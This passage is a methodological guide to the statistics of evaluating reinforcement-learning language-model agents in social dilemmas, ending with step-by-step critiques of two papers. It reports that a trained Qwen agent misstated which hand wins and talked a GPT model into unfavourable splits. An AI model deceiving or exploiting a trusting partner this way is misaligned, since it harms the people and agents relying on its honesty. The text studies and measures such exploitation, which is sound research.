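The intervals are wider than the usual two standard errors because the evaluator has to estimate the spread between runs from the runs themselves. The evaluator therefore uses Student's *t* distribution and multiplies the standard error by 4.3 for three runs and by 2.4 for eight, instead of by 1.96. The first row has no interval because a single run contains no information about how much runs differ.

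To estimate σ_run, the evaluator calculates each run's exploit rate, takes the variance of those rates, and subtracts the part due to episode noise. If eight runs of 20 episodes have rates with a standard deviation of 0.23, their variance is 0.053, of which 0.25/20 = 0.0125 is episode noise. That leaves about 0.04, so σ_run is about 0.2. Without the subtraction, eight identical agents would appear to have a σ_run of about 0.11.

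Training usually costs far more than testing, which affects how to spend a budget. The most efficient number of episodes per run is

$$E = \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}}{\sigma_{\text{run}}}\sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of a run}}{\text{cost of an episode}}}$$

If a training run costs as much as 10,000 episodes, this gives 2.5 × 100 = 250 episodes per run. Beyond 250, the money is better spent on another run than on more episodes.

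### How much training runs differ

When training simulated robots, the random seed can matter as much as the method. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the same algorithm ten times on a running task, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages looked like they came from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). But ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one striking split doesn't show how often this happens.

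Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often statistical tests find a difference between algorithms when none exists. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested whether the groups differed. The tests were designed to give a false positive 5% of the time. With five runs per group, the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, gave one about 10% of the time. Welch's *t*-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, gave one slightly more than 5% of the time. In one example, five runs of an algorithm appeared to outperform five other runs of the same algorithm, with a p-value of 0.031.

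Results for language models are less consistent. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model three times with different seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The gap of almost 8 points was larger than the effect of any change it made to the data or the training recipe. In *WinDOM* (2026), three GRPO runs from the same fine-tuned checkpoint of a model that operates computer screens differed by less than 1 point on each of three tests. GRPO failed on a smaller model that had not been fine-tuned first.

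Neither result shows how much agents trained on social dilemmas will differ between runs. A reward for correct answers pushes every run in the same direction, but a social dilemma can have several stable outcomes, such as mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and small early differences may decide which one a run reaches. An evaluator should therefore expect a larger spread in social dilemmas until several runs show otherwise.

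### Planning the number of runs

A power calculation gives the number of runs needed to detect a difference of a chosen size. To compare two training methods with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ, each method needs about

$$S = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, works this out for a measured standard deviation of 0.05. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain about 99. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

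With the larger standard deviation of 0.2 used above, detecting a 30-point difference in exploit rate takes about 7 runs per method. A 20-point difference takes about 16, and a 10-point difference about 63. A *t*-test needs one or two more in each case. Comparing a trained agent with its base model takes fewer runs, because every run starts from the same base model and only the trained agent varies. Eight runs then give an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 23 points. The base model still needs enough test games, because results can vary between repeated tests, as they did in *The Memory Curse*.

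The weak point of any such plan is the estimate of the standard deviation, which usually comes from a small pilot study. If the true value is 1, an estimate of 0.6 from five runs would not be unusual. Colas and colleagues show that this error could lead an evaluator to plan 7 runs when 17 are needed. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main study than the formula gives.

Few people can afford 20 pilot runs of a large language model, but three runs give a very imprecise estimate of how much scores vary between runs. The scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 have a standard deviation of 4.4 points. If such scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. An evaluator with only three runs can plan for a standard deviation well above the estimate and should present any claim about the method as provisional.

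Sometimes the result that matters is a count of runs, such as how many became exploiters. If all eight runs do, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the method produces exploiters at least 69% of the time, because a method with a lower rate would produce eight exploiters in a row less than 5% of the time. In Piche and colleagues' Trust-and-Split experiment, six of eight runs learned to beat constant defection, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 41% to 93%.

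### Small numbers of episodes

For a claim about one checkpoint, the evaluator needs an interval for its exploit rate. Textbooks usually give the normal approximation, which is the measured rate *p* plus or minus

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

for *n* independent episodes. Ten exploitative episodes out of 20 give 50% ± 22 points. If none of the 20 is exploitative, the formula gives 0% ± 0, as if 20 episodes had proved that the agent never exploits anyone.

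After 20 clean episodes, the evaluator can set an upper limit on the true rate of exploitation by finding the rate that would give this result 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05 gives a limit of 14%. An agent that exploits its partner in one episode out of eight has a 7% chance of getting through 20 episodes cleanly, and one that does so in one episode out of 20 has a 36% chance. Ruling out a rate of 1% or more with the same confidence takes 299 clean episodes.

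Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on 80,000 simulated evaluations with known true rates. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the normal approximation for large samples, but even with 100 questions, the approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also failed on small samples. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval both worked well. The Wilson interval contains every rate that a simple test would not reject. The Bayesian interval comes from treating all rates between 0% and 100% as equally likely, then updating on the data. After *k* exploitative episodes out of *n*, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*), and the interval is its middle 95%.

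| Exploitative episodes | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% | 0% to 17% | 0% to 16% |
| 1 of 20 | −5% to 15% | 1% to 24% | 0% to 25% | 1% to 24% |
| 10 of 20 | 28% to 72% | 30% to 70% | 27% to 73% | 30% to 70% |

The limits in the first row are higher than 14% because these intervals allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end. The exact interval contains the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level, but it is usually wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore prefer the Wilson or Bayesian interval, and standard statistics software calculates both.

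Comparing two checkpoints takes many more episodes than describing one. To tell an exploit rate of 40% from one of 50% with 80% power, each checkpoint needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.5)}{0.1^2} \approx 385$$

episodes. With 20 episodes each, the chance of detecting the difference is only about 10%, so a "non-significant" result would mean almost nothing. Added selectivity combines four such rates. If all four are near 50% and each episode gives one yes-or-no result, detecting 10 points of added selectivity takes about 785 episodes per rate, or 3,140 in total.

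Small tests can give misleading results, as mathematics tests for language models show. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine finished models 20 times each, changing only the evaluation seed. The standard deviation of the scores was between 5 and 15 percentage points. The variation was largest on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems in which one answer changes the score by 3.3 points. Several published gains from reinforcement learning were smaller than the variation in repeated tests of the starting model. The paper recommends averaging at least ten evaluation runs on such tests. Because these runs repeat only the test, they do not measure variation between training runs.

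### Rounds in the same episode are not independent

An evaluator who plays 20 episodes of ten rounds has 200 moves, and it is tempting to put *n* = 200 into the formulas above. But an agent that defects in round three is likely to defect in round four as well, so the second move adds little information. If *m* is the number of rounds per episode and ρ is the correlation between two rounds of the same episode, the moves are worth only

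$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\,\rho}$$

independent observations. With ρ = 0.5, the 200 rounds are worth 200/5.5, or about 36. At a defection rate of 50%, the interval is then about ±16 points instead of the ±7 that 200 independent moves would give.

Doubling the length of episodes to 20 rounds only raises the effective number from 36 to 38, and no length can raise it above 40. Playing 40 episodes of ten rounds takes the same number of moves but raises it to 73. Rounds within an episode can also be negatively correlated. For example, an agent that alternates between cooperation and defection cooperates at almost the same rate in every episode, so treating its rounds as independent overstates the uncertainty.

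When every episode has the same length, the evaluator can calculate one defection rate per episode and treat those 20 numbers as the data, without estimating ρ. Software can also adjust the normal approximation for clusters of related observations, but Bowyer and colleagues found that the adjusted intervals are still too narrow when there are few clusters. A Bayesian model that included the clusters gave accurate intervals.

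With several training runs, the data have another layer. Episodes from the same run share an agent, so they resemble one another more than episodes from different runs do. A two-stage bootstrap keeps both layers. For eight runs of 20 episodes, it works as follows:

1. Draw eight runs at random from the eight, putting each back before the next draw, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
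2. For each run drawn, draw 20 of its episodes in the same way.
3. Calculate the average exploit rate of the 160 episodes.
4. Repeat these steps 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Drawing 160 episodes directly from the combined pool would ignore the differences between runs. In the example above, it would give a standard error of 0.04, half the correct value.

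The bootstrap resamples the existing runs, so it can't add variety that a small set of runs lacks. Colas and colleagues advise against it with fewer than 20 runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend a version of it for three to ten runs. The advice differs because Agarwal and colleagues average over many games. Five runs on each of 26 Atari games give them 130 scores, and they resample the runs within each game. Even so, their intervals were too narrow with three runs. An evaluator with eight runs on one game is in the situation Colas and colleagues describe, and should use a *t* interval on the eight run averages.

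### Giving both agents the same luck

When an evaluator compares two agents, part of the difference comes from the cards, hands or opponents that each happened to get. Testing both agents on the same draws removes much of this noise. If two agents' scores have standard deviations σ_A and σ_B and a correlation *r*, the difference in an episode has the variance

$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\,r\,\sigma_A\,\sigma_B$$

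Separate draws make *r* zero. Shared draws usually make it positive, which lowers the variance.

Suppose AllD and AllC each play ten rounds against an opponent that tosses a coin to decide whether to cooperate. AllD averages 15 points more. If the coin is tossed separately for each agent, the difference varies from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 7.9 points. If both agents face the same tosses, AllD gets 5 points and AllC gets 3 when the opponent cooperates, and they get 1 and 0 when it defects, so the difference in any round is always 2 or 1. The standard deviation over ten rounds falls to 1.6, and the evaluator can measure the difference equally well with one twenty-fifth of the episodes.

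In a game with private hands, both agents should play every deal from both seats. The program should give each random choice its own number, fixed by the episode and the round. If it draws all numbers from a single sequence, one extra draw in agent A's game shifts every later draw, and that game no longer matches the other agent's. Shared draws help less if the opponent reacts to the agent, because the games diverge after the first different move. The evaluator should analyse the score differences between matching episodes, since treating the two sets of scores as separate samples loses the benefit of matching them.

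Researchers can pair training runs in the same way. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares GRPO with a new training method, using the same three seeds for both. For the smaller of two models, the new method scored 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points more than GRPO. The published standard deviations between runs are 0.46 points for GRPO and 0.60 for the new method, so treating the runs as unrelated gives the average difference a standard error of 0.44. Pairing the runs by seed reduces it to 0.10. That estimate is based on only three pairs, but their agreement is much more convincing than the separate averages.

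### Subtracting luck with AIVAT

Poker researchers had a stronger reason to reduce noise, because professional players are expensive and play slowly. In 2015, the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), which professionals consider a huge margin. The result was still only on the edge of statistical significance (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, *AIVAT*, 2016).

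Their method estimates how much of each result came from luck and subtracts it. The simplest version corrects only for the deal. In the Kuhn poker game described earlier, the agent always bets or calls, while the opponent calls with the king or queen, folds the jack, and earns an average of a third of a chip per hand. Before the test, the evaluator guesses that the king is worth 1 chip to the opponent, the queen 0 and the jack −1. These guesses average zero, so the correction is just to subtract the guess for the card the opponent was dealt.

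| Opponent's card | Actual result | Guess | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Queen | +2 or −2 | 0 | +2 or −2 |
| Jack | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The corrected results still average a third of a chip, but they vary less, so measuring the average to within 0.1 chips takes about 600 hands instead of 1,110. The amounts subtracted average zero over all possible deals, whatever the guesses are, so bad guesses make the measurement less precise but don't favour either player.

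AIVAT, short for action-informed value assessment tool, extends this idea to the players' own random choices:

1. Before the test, the evaluator fixes an estimate of what every situation in the game is worth.
2. After each deal, the program subtracts the estimated value of the cards that came and adds the average over all cards that could have come.
3. It makes the same correction at every decision by a player whose action probabilities are known. If that player bluffs 30% of the time, for example, the program removes the luck of having bluffed in this particular hand.
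4. It averages over all the private cards that this player could have held, weighted by how likely the player was to act the same way with each. The opponent couldn't see those cards, so its play would have been the same.

In a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em between copies of one program, correcting for the deal alone lowered the standard deviation per hand from 26.0 chips to 21.3. AIVAT lowered it to 8.1, although it used only one player's strategy and rough estimates of value. With AIVAT, about a tenth as many hands therefore give the same precision as uncorrected results. The 2021 thesis *Search in Imperfect Information Games* reports that AIVAT worked even better for the poker program DeepStack.

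*Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) shows why the evaluator must finalize the estimates before seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm tuned the estimates on the same hands they were evaluating, 10,000 published hands played by the program Pluribus and human professionals. One set of estimates made every player appear to win more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game and about 20 times what poker players consider an immense win rate. Other sets made the same player appear to have won or to have lost, with overwhelming statistical significance in both cases.

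For language models, the method is easiest to apply to deals and scripted opponents, because the evaluator knows the exact probability of each deal and each scripted action. In Trust-and-Split, for example, the evaluator can correct for how often the agent held the winning hand. Correcting for the agent's own choices is harder, because it requires the agent's action probabilities at each decision, and nobody can list every free-form message the agent could have sent.

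### Checkpoints, seeds and comparisons chosen afterwards

Suppose four checkpoints all have a true exploit rate of 50%, and the evaluator tests each in 100 episodes. Each score has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of the four scores will be about 55% on average, which is 1.03 standard errors too high. With ten checkpoints, the excess grows to 1.5 standard errors. Retesting the selected checkpoint on fresh episodes removes this bias, as it does when choosing the strongest exploiter from a pool.

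The choice of checkpoint can also change which training run looks best, so fresh episodes don't solve the problem for claims about the training method. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), one of two GRPO runs on grade-school mathematics peaked at 55.3% after 150 steps and ended at 52.0%, while the other reached its highest score, 53.6%, at the last step. The first run therefore scores higher than the second when their best checkpoints are compared, but lower when their last checkpoints are.

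A comparison between two methods is unfair if they use different rules for which score to report. Agarwal and colleagues found that the published results for CURL, a method for learning Atari games, were maximum scores, while those for an older method called DER were scores from the end of training. When they scored DER by CURL's rule, it did much better than CURL. The evaluator should write down the rule before training, for example "the checkpoint after 500 steps", and apply it to every run of every method. If the rule is to take the best checkpoint on a validation test, all methods need the same number of checkpoints and the same validation test.

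Selecting seeds has the same effect as selecting checkpoints. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several code libraries included a search for the best random seed, and Henderson and colleagues found papers that reported only the best few of their runs. A single seed can mislead even if nobody selected it for its result. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a new training method with GRPO on competition mathematics and uses seed 42 for its main experiment. The new method's first-attempt accuracy was 1.0 percentage point higher than GRPO's with that seed, but 0.1 and 0.5 points lower with the other two. With 256 attempts per problem, the new method was ahead with all three seeds, but its lead was again largest with seed 42.

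*Let's Play Again* (2019) treats the choice of seed as a problem of multiple comparisons, which also arises when an evaluator tests many opponents and prompts. Suppose training had no effect, and the evaluator compares the agent with its base model against three opponents under four prompts. If the 12 tests are independent and each has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.0042. Detecting a true difference then takes more data. Telling a 40% rate from a 50% rate, for example, takes about 670 episodes per checkpoint instead of 385. The evaluator can avoid most of the extra episodes by naming one main comparison in advance, such as added selectivity under the training prompt, and labelling the others as exploratory.

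### Showing every run

An average across training runs can describe an agent that no run produced. If the agents from four runs never exploit their partners and the agents from four others do so 80% of the time, the average exploit rate is 40%, but a new run with the same method will probably produce an agent at one of the two extremes.

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two standard algorithms on 59 simulated control tasks, with 100 runs per task, and found that uneven results are common. The scores were compatible with a bell curve in only about 32% of cases, and most of the rest were lopsided or had two peaks. On one task, 30% of the runs failed, but their scores fell outside one standard deviation of the average, so reporting only that range would hide them. Reporting only the standard error would hide them even more, because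 the standard error shrinks as the number of runs grows, while the differences between runs remain.

The interquartile mean, a common remedy for outliers, can hide exploitation that appears in only a few training runs. It drops the highest and lowest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it, and it suits comparisons of algorithms over many games, where one unusual game can dominate an ordinary average. But if agents from two of eight runs exploit their partners 90% of the time and agents from the other six never do, the interquartile mean is zero.

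Results from eight runs are clearest in a plot with one point per run, an interval around each point calculated from that run's episodes, and a horizontal line for the base model. Readers can then see whether most runs moved a little or a few moved a lot. For more runs, Tanaka and Mahmood draw every learning curve faintly and highlight the actual runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Runs that crashed or ended in gibberish belong on the plot too, marked separately, because leaving them out is another way of selecting seeds.

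## Two published results checked step by step

Piche and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning taught a small language model to exploit larger ones, and that agents trained with a different method resisted such exploitation. Arumugam and colleagues report that a new training objective made two language models harder to exploit. To check such claims, a reader needs to know which standard of fair play the researchers used, who the opponents were, what the score measures, how the base model scored, how many runs and episodes the researchers used, and which choices they made after seeing results.

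### What exploitation can earn in Trust-and-Split

The first paper defines fair play most clearly in a prompt that tells a model to play tit-for-tat in Trust-and-Split, the coin-dividing game with private hands. The prompt defines cooperation as being honest about one's hand and leaving all ten coins to the player who values them more, and defection as lying about the hand and claiming all ten. This combines an honesty standard with a payoff standard, and an agent can break one without breaking the other.

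Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The table gives each player's average points per round, assuming that each player holds the winning hand half the time and that two players who both claim all ten coins get five each.

| How they play | Agent | Other player |
|---|---|---|
| Both leave the coins to the winning hand | 50 | 50 |
| Agent always claims all ten, other player cooperates | 52.5 | 25 |
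| Agent talks the other player out of every coin | 55 | 0 |
| Both always claim all ten | 27.5 | 27.5 |

Exploitation can raise the agent's average by at most 5 points over full cooperation, but it can lower the other player's from 50 to 0. The agent's own reward is therefore a poor measure of exploitation in this game. An agent whose reward rises from 20 to 50 may be learning to cooperate. Piche and colleagues plotted both players' rewards, and the opponent's curve matters more.

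### Opponents trained to cooperate or defect

Piche and colleagues trained two kinds of reference opponent for this game. They trained the defectors with ordinary GRPO in self-play, rewarding each copy of the model for its own points. They trained the cooperators with the same algorithm but used the sum of both players' points as the reward.

The researchers checked that the labels matched the agents' behavior. Pairs of cooperators reached the highest possible joint score, pairs of defectors did badly, and defectors easily exploited cooperators.

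The defectors test whether an agent can handle greed, but not whether it can handle lies. In self-play they learned to describe their hands honestly and then claim all the coins anyway.

### How Advantage Alignment produces reciprocity

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, introduced the method that Piche and colleagues adapted for language models. The method adds a term for the other player to the agent's own advantage:

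$$C_t = A_t + \beta\gamma\,B_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k$$

Here *C* is the credit that the agent's move in round *t* receives, *A* is the agent's own advantage in a round, and *B* is the other player's. The discount γ gives less weight to rounds further back, and β sets the strength of the added term. If earlier rounds went well for the agent, the sum is positive, and the agent gets extra credit for moves that help the other player. If they went badly, the sum is negative, and the agent gets extra credit for moves that hurt the other player.

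The prisoner's dilemma settings are β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Suppose cooperating in round three has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1.5 for the other player. If the agent's advantage was +1 in each of the first two rounds, the sum is 0.81 + 0.9 = 1.71, and the credit is −0.5 + 0.45 × 1.5 × 1.71 = +0.65. Training then makes cooperation more likely, although it leaves the agent worse off in that round. If the agent's advantage was −1 in both earlier rounds, the credit is −1.65 and cooperation becomes less likely.

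Setting β to zero turns the method back into ordinary GRPO, which makes a clean control. Piche and colleagues ran this control with three seeds while keeping the stored earlier opponents. These runs ended in mutual defection, so the cooperation depends on the added term.

The choice of β needs more caution. Piche and colleagues tried three values and kept, for each game, the smallest that reliably moved training away from greedy play, which was 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma and 2 for Trust-and-Split. Values that were too large caused a failure in which an agent could increase the added term by doing badly itself, because two negative advantages multiply to a positive number. Such tuning is normal, but a success rate is unbiased only if it comes from seeds that were not used for tuning.

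### One run against GPT-5 nano

In the December 2025 version, the main evidence of exploitation was a single training run. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct played Trust-and-Split against GPT-5 nano, a small closed model from OpenAI that did not learn during the run. Qwen did poorly at first. After about 150 training steps it began to pull ahead, and then its reward rose while GPT-5 nano's fell. Since the curve starts at the base model and the opponent never changes, Qwen's later rewards can be compared directly with the base model's.

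In some conversations Qwen misstated which hand beats which, proposed a split that favoured itself, and got GPT-5 nano to accept. The transcripts don't show how much of the gap these false statements caused, because an agent can also lower a cooperative partner's score without lying, by claiming every coin. Counting false claims at several checkpoints, separated by whether Qwen held the winning hand, would have shown how often it lied and whether it lied only when that helped.

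Piche and colleagues used one seed because a run cost about $300 in OpenAI fees and took 56 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. With one success in one run, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 2.5% to 100%. The run proves that the method can produce an exploiter, but in the December text they made the stronger claim that such an agent can "reliably exploit" a closed model. Eight runs would have cost around $2,400 in fees and could have supported or refuted the claim of reliability.

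In the current version, dated 2 November 2026, the main victim is now GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights are public. All three training runs learned to exploit it, which gives an exact confidence interval of 29% to 100% for the success rate. The GPT-5 nano run, which still has only one seed, has moved to an appendix. The profile page of Juan Duque, a researcher at the Montreal AI institute Mila, lists the paper as accepted by *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, with the date 3 November 2026.

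Testing a second victim strengthens the finding more than extra runs against GPT-5 nano would have, because it shows that the weakness isn't limited to one model. Both victims are OpenAI models, though, and GPT-OSS-120B ran at low reasoning effort. In the example that Piche and colleagues print, its reasoning dealt with arithmetic and never mentioned that its partner might be deceiving it. At a higher setting, its reasoning might include that possibility.

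### The contrast with Advantage Alignment agents

The second half of the argument is that the same attack fails against agents trained with Advantage Alignment. Piche and colleagues froze those agents and trained a new ordinary learner against each, which is a much harder test than a match against fixed defectors. The new learners learned to cooperate, which is the best response to an agent that plays something like tit-for-tat.

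In the December version, this test covered only six of the eight agents, the ones with the highest collective payoff. The other two had become greedy. With six successes out of eight, the exact 95% interval for the success rate is 35% to 97%, and the Wilson interval is 41% to 93%. Someone who trains a single agent with this method therefore can't count on getting a cooperative one.

Leaving out two agents does little to weaken the paper's claim that its agents resist exploitation, but it does weaken the claim that learners end up cooperating. A constant defector is hard to exploit, so the omitted agents would probably have resisted the new learners too. But the best response to a constant defector is to defect, so including the two greedy agents would have lowered the average reward. The November version averages over all eight agents, which removes the objection.

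The revision also strengthens the comparison between the two kinds of victim. In December, the learner became an exploiter in the only run against GPT-5 nano, and there were six runs against Advantage Alignment. If none of those six produced an exploiter and the choice of victim made no difference, the one exploiter would appear in the GPT-5 nano run one time in seven. In the revision, all three runs against GPT-OSS-120B produced exploiters and none of the eight against Advantage Alignment did. If the choice of victim made no difference, the chance of all three exploiters appearing in the GPT-OSS-120B runs would be 1 in 165.

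Experience with the game is another possible explanation. The Advantage Alignment agents had trained on Trust-and-Split for about 48 hours, while the OpenAI models played it without such training. But the trained cooperators had also practised the game, and defectors still exploited them easily, so practice alone doesn't protect an agent from exploitation.

The number of training steps the new learners took is less certain. A run against an Advantage Alignment agent took about 12 hours and a run against GPT-OSS-120B about 56, but a larger model responds more slowly, so the hours don't show how many steps each run included. The learner needed roughly 150 steps to start exploiting GPT-5 nano. The failure to exploit Advantage Alignment agents means little unless those learners trained for at least that many steps, and even then it only sets a lower bound on the agents' exploitability.

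The revised appendix explains why some runs failed. In these runs, the software that generated the model's text and the software that trained it came to assign different probabilities to the same words. The updates became unreliable, the model's language drifted, and the model stopped following the answer format. The extra retries slowed these runs down, and because every run had the same amount of time, they also got fewer training steps. Better software might therefore raise the success rate above six in eight. A new user with the same software problem should expect similar failures.

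### Whether the cooperative agents exploit cooperators

The games against cooperators show how these agents treat a trusting partner. The November version gives payoffs from 256 test games per seed. The Advantage Alignment agents averaged 44.9 points in these games, and their cooperating partners averaged 37.1.

Neither the agents nor their partners reached the 50 points of full cooperation, so on average the agents pass the baseline test. But the partners fell short of that baseline by 12.9 points, and the agents by only 5.1.

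The two greedy runs could explain most of the difference. In the table above, an agent that always claims all ten coins finishes 27.5 points ahead of a cooperator. Two such runs out of eight would produce an average gap of 6.9 points even if the other six agents finished level with their partners, and the measured gap is 7.8. If that is what happened, six agents were close to fair and two were exploiters, so the average doesn't describe any of them. Publishing the eight pairs of scores would show whether this is the case.

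The example games also leave it unclear whether the agent forgives defection. In December, Piche and colleagues described the strategy in Split No-Comm, a version of the game without messages, as close to grim trigger, which never forgives. But the November version of the paper includes a game in which the agent retaliates for two rounds and then forgives. Agents trained with different seeds may have learned different strategies. A table of how often each agent returns to cooperation would be more informative than either example.

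### What the "exploit" column measures

Arumugam and colleagues call their method Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization, or SEPO. It scores an agent by

$$J = u - \lambda_e e - \lambda_c c - \lambda_x x$$

where *u* is the agent's payoff against a pool of training opponents, *e* is what adversaries gain against the agent, *c* is how often it colludes with a willing partner, and *x* is harm to others or to the joint result. The λs are weights that differ by game. The researchers first fine-tuned Gemma 4 E4B-it and Qwen 3.5-4B, two small language models, on records of expert play, and then trained them with this score. They tested both in the prisoner's dilemma, an auction, negotiation and Kuhn poker.

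The "Exploit" column in their tables measures how much the adversaries took from the agent, so it is not the agent's exploit rate.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the first two terms can give a fair agent and an exploitative one the same score. The game lasts eight rounds and λₑ is 2.4. Suppose the training opponent plays tit-for-tat and the adversary always defects. A tit-for-tat agent earns 3 points a round with the training opponent and loses 5/8 of a point a round to the adversary, so it scores 3 − 2.4 × 0.625 = 1.5. An agent that always defects earns 12/8 = 1.5 points a round with the training opponent and loses nothing to the adversary, so it also scores 1.5. Only the collusion and harm terms can separate the two agents, and the result tables don't list the collusion term.

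The definition of *e* also changes within the paper. The method section defines it as the adversary's payoff minus a fair payoff, which in this game is the 3 points for mutual cooperation. The metrics section defines it as the adversary's payoff minus the agent's. The table lists an exploit value of 5.000 for Qwen's base model. The first definition allows at most 5 − 3 = 2, so the column must use the second.

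Even then, Qwen's 5.000 is puzzling. If it is an average per round, Qwen cooperated in every round with adversaries that always defected. Three of the four training opponents are tit-for-tat, a generous version of it and grim trigger. Each would have given an unconditional cooperator 3 points a round, for an average of at least 2.25 over the pool. Qwen averaged 1.641, so on this reading it must have defected against partners who were willing to cooperate while cooperating with ones who never did. If 5.000 is instead a total per game, Qwen lost one round per game, the same result that 0.625 per round would mean for Gemma. Checking the move logs would settle which reading is right.

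The test's design has strengths. The researchers average the results against each adversary separately, so a good result against one can't hide a bad result against another, and they test the base, fine-tuned and final models on the same games. They also warn that a strategy used in both the training and adversary pools would cancel the safety signal, but their list has overlaps in three of the five games. In Kuhn poker, for instance, the near-equilibrium player is both a training opponent and an adversary.

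### Text and tables that disagree

For Gemma in the prisoner's dilemma, the text reports the same exploit value, 0.625, for the base, fine-tuned and SEPO models. The table beside it lists 0.703, 0.828 and 0.703 respectively. The text also reports that every safety score is negative and that fine-tuning improved safety from −0.297 to −0.048. In the table, all three scores are positive, and fine-tuning lowered safety from 0.761 to 0.455.

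The apparent harm from fine-tuning amounts to eight rounds out of 320. Arumugam and colleagues played 20 episodes against each of two adversaries, which makes 40 games of eight rounds. Each extra round in which only the adversary defects raises the average by 5/(8 × 40) = 1/64. The value 0.703 therefore corresponds to 45 such rounds, after subtracting any in which only Gemma defected, and 0.828 corresponds to 53.

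The claim that fine-tuning "consistently" weakened the models across all games fares no better. The main tables allow eight comparisons with the base model.

| Game | Gemma: base to fine-tuned | Qwen: base to fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.703 to 0.828, worse | 5.000 to 3.125, better |
| Auction | 0.146 to 0.000, better | 0.042 to 0.250, worse |
| Negotiation | 0.06 to 6.03, worse | 1.50 to 2.00, worse |
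| Kuhn poker | 0.211 to 0.000, better | 0.705 to 0.347, better |

Fine-tuning made the models easier to exploit in four cases and harder in four. In a longer table of ten comparisons in the appendix, they became easier to exploit in five, harder in four and did not change in one. Gemma became much easier to exploit in negotiation, apparently because it learned to concede on every item, but this one result doesn't show that fine-tuning generally has that effect.

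The choice of which negotiation results to put in the main text also favours the method. The game had two versions, a simple one with a single pie to divide and a harder one with several items and private values. In the main text, Arumugam and colleagues report Gemma on the harder version and Qwen on the simple one, and say they chose these combinations on empirical grounds. To their credit, they report the other two combinations in an appendix. In both of those, SEPO left the model easier to exploit than the base model. The same happened with Gemma on the harder version, where the value rose from 0.06 to 0.14. Only Qwen on the simple version improved on the base model.

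The researchers present Gemma's payoff gain on the harder version, from 6.04 to 10.93, as their best result. Its relative advantage also rose, from −0.04 to 0.17. If that measure is treated as one pooled ratio, Gemma went from earning about 8% less than its opponents to earning about 41% more. Gemma may be trading skillfully, or it may be taking more from partners who concede, since one of the training opponents is a strategy built to concede. The opponents' payoffs before and after training would help to tell which.

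### A zero in Kuhn poker

The paper's strongest claim is about Kuhn poker, a three-card game. Arumugam and colleagues say that both models reached zero exploitability and that their play converged to the equilibrium against the adversaries in the pool. Qwen's results by stage were as follows.

| Stage | Exploit value, chips per hand | Payoff against training pool, chips per hand |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.705 | 0.033 |
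| After fine-tuning | 0.347 | −0.113 |
| SEPO, step 75 | 0.000 | −0.267 |
| SEPO, final | 0.847 | 0.031 |

The zero comes from a checkpoint that the researchers picked after seeing the results. They disclose this and advise others to monitor the exploit value throughout training. If they had always reported the last checkpoint, the finding would have reversed, because SEPO ended at a higher value than the base model. The reported checkpoints in the other games also vary, from step 25 to the end of training. The listed seeds are 42 for sampling games and 0 for generating text, and the compute budget shows one SEPO run for Qwen in Kuhn poker, so it is unknown whether a second run would fall to zero at step 75, or at all.

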